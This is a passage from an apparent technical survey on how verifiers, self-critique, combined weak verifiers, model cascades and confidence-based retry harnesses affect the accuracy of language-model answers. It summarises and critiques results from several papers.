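Retrying after a rejection can also remove the benefit of a verifier. Suppose the model always gets the same 60% of questions right and the other 40% wrong, and the verifier judges each new attempt independently. With up to three attempts per question, the system answers 79% of the questions with 75% accuracy. With up to 15, it answers 99% with 61% accuracy, because the verifier eventually accepts a wrong answer to almost every question the model gets wrong.

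### Formal checks

A formal verifier avoids this problem because it applies fixed rules to the answer, so its verdict does not depend on the generator's confidence or training text. Examples are Lean, which checks mathematical proofs step by step, and programs that run tests on code. In graph coloring, where no two connected points in a network may share a color, a checker only has to look at every connection. If a verifier is sound (it never accepts a wrong answer), retrying can raise coverage without lowering the accuracy of accepted answers.

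The guarantee covers only what the rules check, so a program can pass every test and still contain a bug. Some claims are also much harder to check than others. Checking every connection can confirm that a coloring is valid, but not that no valid coloring exists.

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed a general design around such checks. A language model suggests a plan, and a bank of critics examines it. Hard critics check correctness, such as whether each action is possible when the plan calls for it. Soft critics assess qualities such as style, and may be language models. A controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the cycle repeats until the plan passes at least all the hard critics.

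The system's soundness comes entirely from the hard critics, while its coverage depends on whether the language model ever generates a valid plan. With VAL, a standard plan validator, as the critic and up to 15 rounds of feedback, accuracy reached 82% in Blocks World, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, and 70% in Logistics. Accuracy reached only about 10% in a version of Blocks World with obfuscated names, where accepted plans were just as reliable but the model rarely produced a valid one.

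The paper also argues that language models cannot plan or verify plans by themselves. Its evidence comes from models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which current systems far surpass. External checking is useful even if that claim is wrong, because a strong planner still makes some mistakes and a sound critic catches every mistake its rules cover.

### Self-critique against an outside check

If models could reliably criticize their own answers, a separate verifier would be unnecessary. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested whether GPT-4 could do this on three tasks where a program can check every answer: graph coloring, planning, and the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. In one version of the system, GPT-4 proposed and judged solutions for up to 15 rounds. In another, a sound checker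 judged them.

Self-critique made results worse on almost all the tasks, and more rounds made them even worse. GPT-4 often rejected its own valid solutions and then replaced them with invalid ones. An earlier study of planning, *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), also attributed the poor results of self-critique to errors by the model acting as verifier.

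With the sound checker, performance improved substantially on every task. The amount of feedback often made little difference, so Stechly and colleagues removed the feedback altogether. They sent GPT-4 the same prompt repeatedly, with no record of its earlier attempts, until the checker accepted a solution. This kept most of the gain. On these tasks, the improvement came mainly from making more attempts and having a reliable signal for when to stop, and did not require GPT-4 to get better at doubting its answers.

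### Combining weak verifiers

Most questions have no formal check, but developers can choose from many imperfect learned verifiers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 reward models and language-model judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Llama 3.3 70B wrote many answers to each question, and the combined verifier picked one. The generation-verification gap is the share of questions on which the model wrote at least one right answer but the verifier picked a wrong one.

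Success rates varied by up to 37.5% between individual verifiers, so a plain average gives poor ones too much influence. Weights chosen using the correct labels for all the answers beat a plain average by up to 11.2 percentage points. With labels for only 1% of the answers, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average.

Their method, Weaver, needs very few labels because it estimates each verifier's accuracy from how often the verifiers agree. The two verifiers from the earlier example each accept 62% of answers. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept the same answer about 38% of the time. When only their errors are independent, both accept the same answer about 50% of the time, because both tend to accept right answers. A developer who knows that 60% of the answers are right, and assumes that the two verifiers are equally accurate, can use this extra agreement to work out that each accepts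 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones.

Weaver's calculation assumes that verifiers make their mistakes independently. With the partly shared errors in the table, both verifiers accept about 53% of the answers, and the same calculation gives acceptance rates of 93% and 15%. An answer that passes both would appear to have a 98% chance of being right, when the true figure is 92%. The combined verifier is overconfident because the calculation treats agreement caused by shared errors as evidence of accuracy. This overconfidence does less harm when the system only has to pick the best of several answers than when it has to decide whether to answer at all.

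Weaver beat majority voting, which picks the most common answer without using a verifier, by 13.5%, and plain averaging by 17.1%. The second gain is surprisingly large, since elsewhere in the paper even weights learned from all the correct labels beat averaging by only 7.8% on average. The two comparisons with averaging may use different tests or baselines. Llama 3.3 with Weaver reached an average accuracy of 87.7%, close to OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini.

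Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that beating majority voting can take 10 to 128 times the computation per question. To reduce this, they trained a single verifier with 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined scores. It kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for verification by up to 99.97%, although the system still had to generate all the candidate answers.

### Passing a question on after a failed check

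A meta-controller can bring in a stronger model when a verifier rejects an answer. *A Neurosymbolic Fast and Slow Architecture for Graph Coloring* (2024) describes SOFAI-v2, a system in which a language model makes the first attempts at coloring a graph. The system accepts a coloring from the model only if a checker finds no violations. If the attempts fail, a separate solver takes over.

*Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) extended the design to two language models as SOFAI-LM. IBM's Granite 3.3 8B proposes an answer without a long chain of reasoning. A "metacognitive" module checks the answer, lists the errors and prompts Granite to try again, up to 15 times. If Granite still fails or stops improving, the module passes the problem to DeepSeek R1 8B, which reasons at length.

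The system solved 42% of graph-coloring problems with 25 points, compared with 2% for DeepSeek R1 alone. On code debugging, it solved 70% of the Python problems and 73% of the C++ problems, compared with 37% and 40%. It also took less time on average than the reasoning model.

These results show the value of a checker more than the value of metacognition. The module counts the conflicting connections in a coloring or runs hidden tests on the code, and never reads either model's confidence. Granite had up to 15 attempts with accurate feedback, while DeepSeek R1 alone had none. In debugging, the feedback could include a failed test with its expected output, which a developer has only if someone has already written the tests. A fairer comparison would give the reasoning model the same checker and computing time.

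Giving DeepSeek R1 Granite's failed attempts helped it fix code but made it worse at graph coloring. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that a failed program usually needs only a local repair, while a failed coloring may need changes throughout. Their published procedure returns DeepSeek R1's answer without checking it. Running the checker once more would let the system decline to answer when both models have failed.

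### Withholding the doubtful half

The cascade that Liu proposed alongside the results on homogenized answers uses the model's uncertainty. It runs several detectors, starting with those that need the least computation. Token entropy comes first because the model already produces the necessary probabilities. The system flags answers with very high entropy and accepts those with very low entropy. Only the cases in between go to the next detector, which measures how closely the question resembles others in a collection.

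Liu tested these two stages on 401 TruthfulQA questions. The cascade skipped the second detector on 228 of them and had an AUROC of 0.538, compared with 0.532 for running both detectors on every question. It saved computation without losing accuracy, but both versions were close to chance, so accuracy had little room to fall.

In the headline result, accuracy on 500 school maths problems from GSM8K rose from 84.4% to 93.2% when the system answered only half the questions. This test used token entropy alone rather than the full cascade. The system made no extra attempts, so the whole gain came from choosing which answers to withhold.

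The figures imply that the 250 answers the system gave included 17 mistakes, while the 250 it withheld included 61, so the withheld answers were 75.6% accurate. Under the scoring rule from Terven and colleagues, withholding them is worthwhile only if the user requires confidence above 75.6%.

Response length again worked better than entropy. Withholding the longest half of the responses raised accuracy to 96.0%, with ten mistakes instead of 17. A stricter entropy cutoff did not help either, since keeping only the 30% of answers with the lowest entropy gave an accuracy of just 92.0%. Liu notes that length did not predict correctness on factual questions, so a developer would need to find out which signal works for each kind of task.

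### Choosing how much effort to spend

Some controllers act before the model answers. In *Think²*, Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026) tested a MetaController that labels each question FAST or SLOW. A FAST question gets a direct answer, and a SLOW one gets a longer prompt that asks the model to plan, monitor its work and evaluate the result. The MetaController is the same model that answers the question, with a different prompt and a limit of 60 tokens. It judges the wording of the question without measuring the model's confidence.

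Routing raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy at predicting the output of programs from 55.9% to 57.9%, compared with using the longer prompt every time, but it lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on CorrectBench, a test of finding and correcting errors, from 68.1% to 57.3%. Elenjical and colleagues think that the controller misclassified short but difficult questions as easy, and that the system had no way to recover once the controller had chosen FAST. They suggest that future versions should switch to the longer process when the model's uncertainty rises.

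On several tests, accuracy was identical with and without routing. Llama-3-8B, for example, scored 69.55% on GSM8K both ways. This would happen if the controller labelled every question SLOW. Llama scored higher, at 80.7%, when it answered every question directly.

The paper also reports a threefold increase in successful self-correction with the longer prompt. Human evaluators found that the longer prompt led to a better answer after 12 of 24 errors, compared with 7 of 43 for the other prompts combined. Chain-of-thought alone led to a better answer after 3 of 12 errors, so its difference from the longer prompt is smaller, and the sample is too small to establish it.

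Monitor-Generate-Verify also starts by assessing the question, but adds a check at the end. Oh and Gobet (2025) derived the framework in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* from psychological theories of how people monitor their own thinking. They argue that systems that generate an answer and then verify it often commit too early to a poor approach. They present algorithms but state that they have not validated them empirically.

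*Before you ‹think›, monitor* (Oh, 2025) implements part of the framework with Llama-3.1-8B. The model first rates a problem's difficulty $d$ from 0 to 1. It then chooses one of 20 strategies and writes a solution with a budget of $400 + 400d$ tokens. It scores its own solution on four qualities, including coherence and consistency. If the average is at least 0.85, the system stops. Otherwise it tries again, for up to three attempts in total, and returns the solution with the highest score.

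Self-Verification and Self-Refine were tested on 659 GSM8K problems. In Self-Verification, the model writes three solutions and checks them by working backwards. In Self-Refine, it criticizes and revises a single solution.

| Method | Accuracy | Average time | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Verification | 67.1% | 7.5 s | 1.2 |
| Self-Refine | 68.4% | 7.0 s | 2.0 |
| Monitor-Generate-Verify | 75.4% | 9.6 s | 1.3 |

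About 70% of the problems took only one cycle, so repeated attempts probably explain little of the gain. Better doubt may explain it, but so may the 20 strategies the system was given. They came from an earlier project in which GPT-4 labelled the skills that GSM8K problems require, so they were tailored to this test. Oh ran each method only once and did not include a plain prompt as a baseline. In the study by Elenjical and colleagues, the older Llama-3-8B scored 80.7% on GSM8K with a direct prompt. The prompts and test samples differed, but all three of Oh's methods may have done worse than simply asking for the answer. Oh also calls self-verification "fundamentally unreliable" and suggests replacing it with a much larger model or an external checker.

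### Retrying when confidence is low

The most direct test of whether a model's own doubt can guide its effort is the metacognitive harness that Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) describe in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*. They first asked nine models to state their confidence before and after solving problems. Higher confidence generally went with higher accuracy, but the models did not consistently reason for longer when their confidence was low. The harness supplies this missing link in five steps:

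1. The model sees the problem and states how likely it is to know the answer, without trying to solve it.
2. It solves the problem, then states its confidence in the answer and gives a reason.
3. A small classifier combines the two numbers and decides whether to trust the answer or try again. The researchers fit it to 100 graded questions from outside the test sets.
4. On a retry, the model sees its earlier answers, confidence and reasons for doubt, but not its earlier reasoning, which might lead it into the same mistake.
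5. If there are several attempts, a fresh run of a language model picks one. It sees the answers and reasoning in random order, but not the confidence.

The last step hides the stated confidence because confidence hardly varied between attempts at the same problem. Its typical standard deviation was 0.048 within a problem and 0.270 across problems. Stated confidence could therefore help identify hard problems but was of little use for choosing between answers to the same problem.

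Cao and colleagues tested the harness with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1,859 questions covering expert-level science, programming and visual reasoning. The last column of the table gives the share of questions with at least one correct attempt.

| Method | Accuracy | Attempts | Cost per question | At least one right attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 | 48.3% |
| Self-Refine | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 | 56.6% |
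| Forced longer reasoning | 51.5% | 1.0 | $0.67 | 51.5% |
| Four attempts, reward model picks | 49.8% | 4.0 | $1.32 | 60.5% |
| Four attempts, language model picks | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 | 60.5% |
| Metacognitive harness | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 | 62.2% |

The harness was more accurate than making four attempts at every question and cost little more than half as much, though it still cost 2.7 times as much as a single attempt. Self-Refine gained less accuracy but cost less per point gained, about 4 cents compared with 6. The reward model's poor result shows how much depends on the verifier. Four attempts could have raised accuracy by another 12.2 points, but the reward model achieved only 1.5 of them.

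Most of the harness's gain came from questions on which the model's first answer had low or medium confidence. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% in the low group and from 36% to 55% in the medium group, but fell slightly in the high group, from 67% to 64%. The model's first answer was wrong on a third of the high-confidence questions, and the harness did not reduce the number of errors there.

The researchers also tested whether the gain came from the model's doubt or from extra attempts, using a version that made the same average number of attempts but chose at random which questions to retry. On just 100 questions, a single attempt scored 44.0%, random retries 45.7% and the full harness 47.0%. More than half of the three-point gain therefore came from extra attempts. The remaining 1.3 points amount to about one question, far too few to show that the model's doubt improved accuracy, since the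 95% interval for the harness runs from 37% to 57%.

The same test gives stronger evidence that the doubt was informative. When the harness stopped after one attempt, its answer was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% when it stopped at random. The signal identified questions that did not need another attempt. On the questions that did, a retry helped only if the model could find the right answer and the final step could select it.

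The researchers tested the full harness only with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it is also unclear how well it would work with other models. Sonnet was the only one of the nine models whose confidence passed all their checks for calibration and discrimination. Most of the others discriminated between right and wrong answers reasonably well but were badly calibrated, and the fitted classifier corrected much of the miscalibration. For example, it reduced the ECE of Gemini 3 Flash's confidence from about 0.5 to 0.149. Gemini's combined AUROC was 0.834, higher than Sonnet's 0.757, so the harness might work at least as well with a model that failed the checks.
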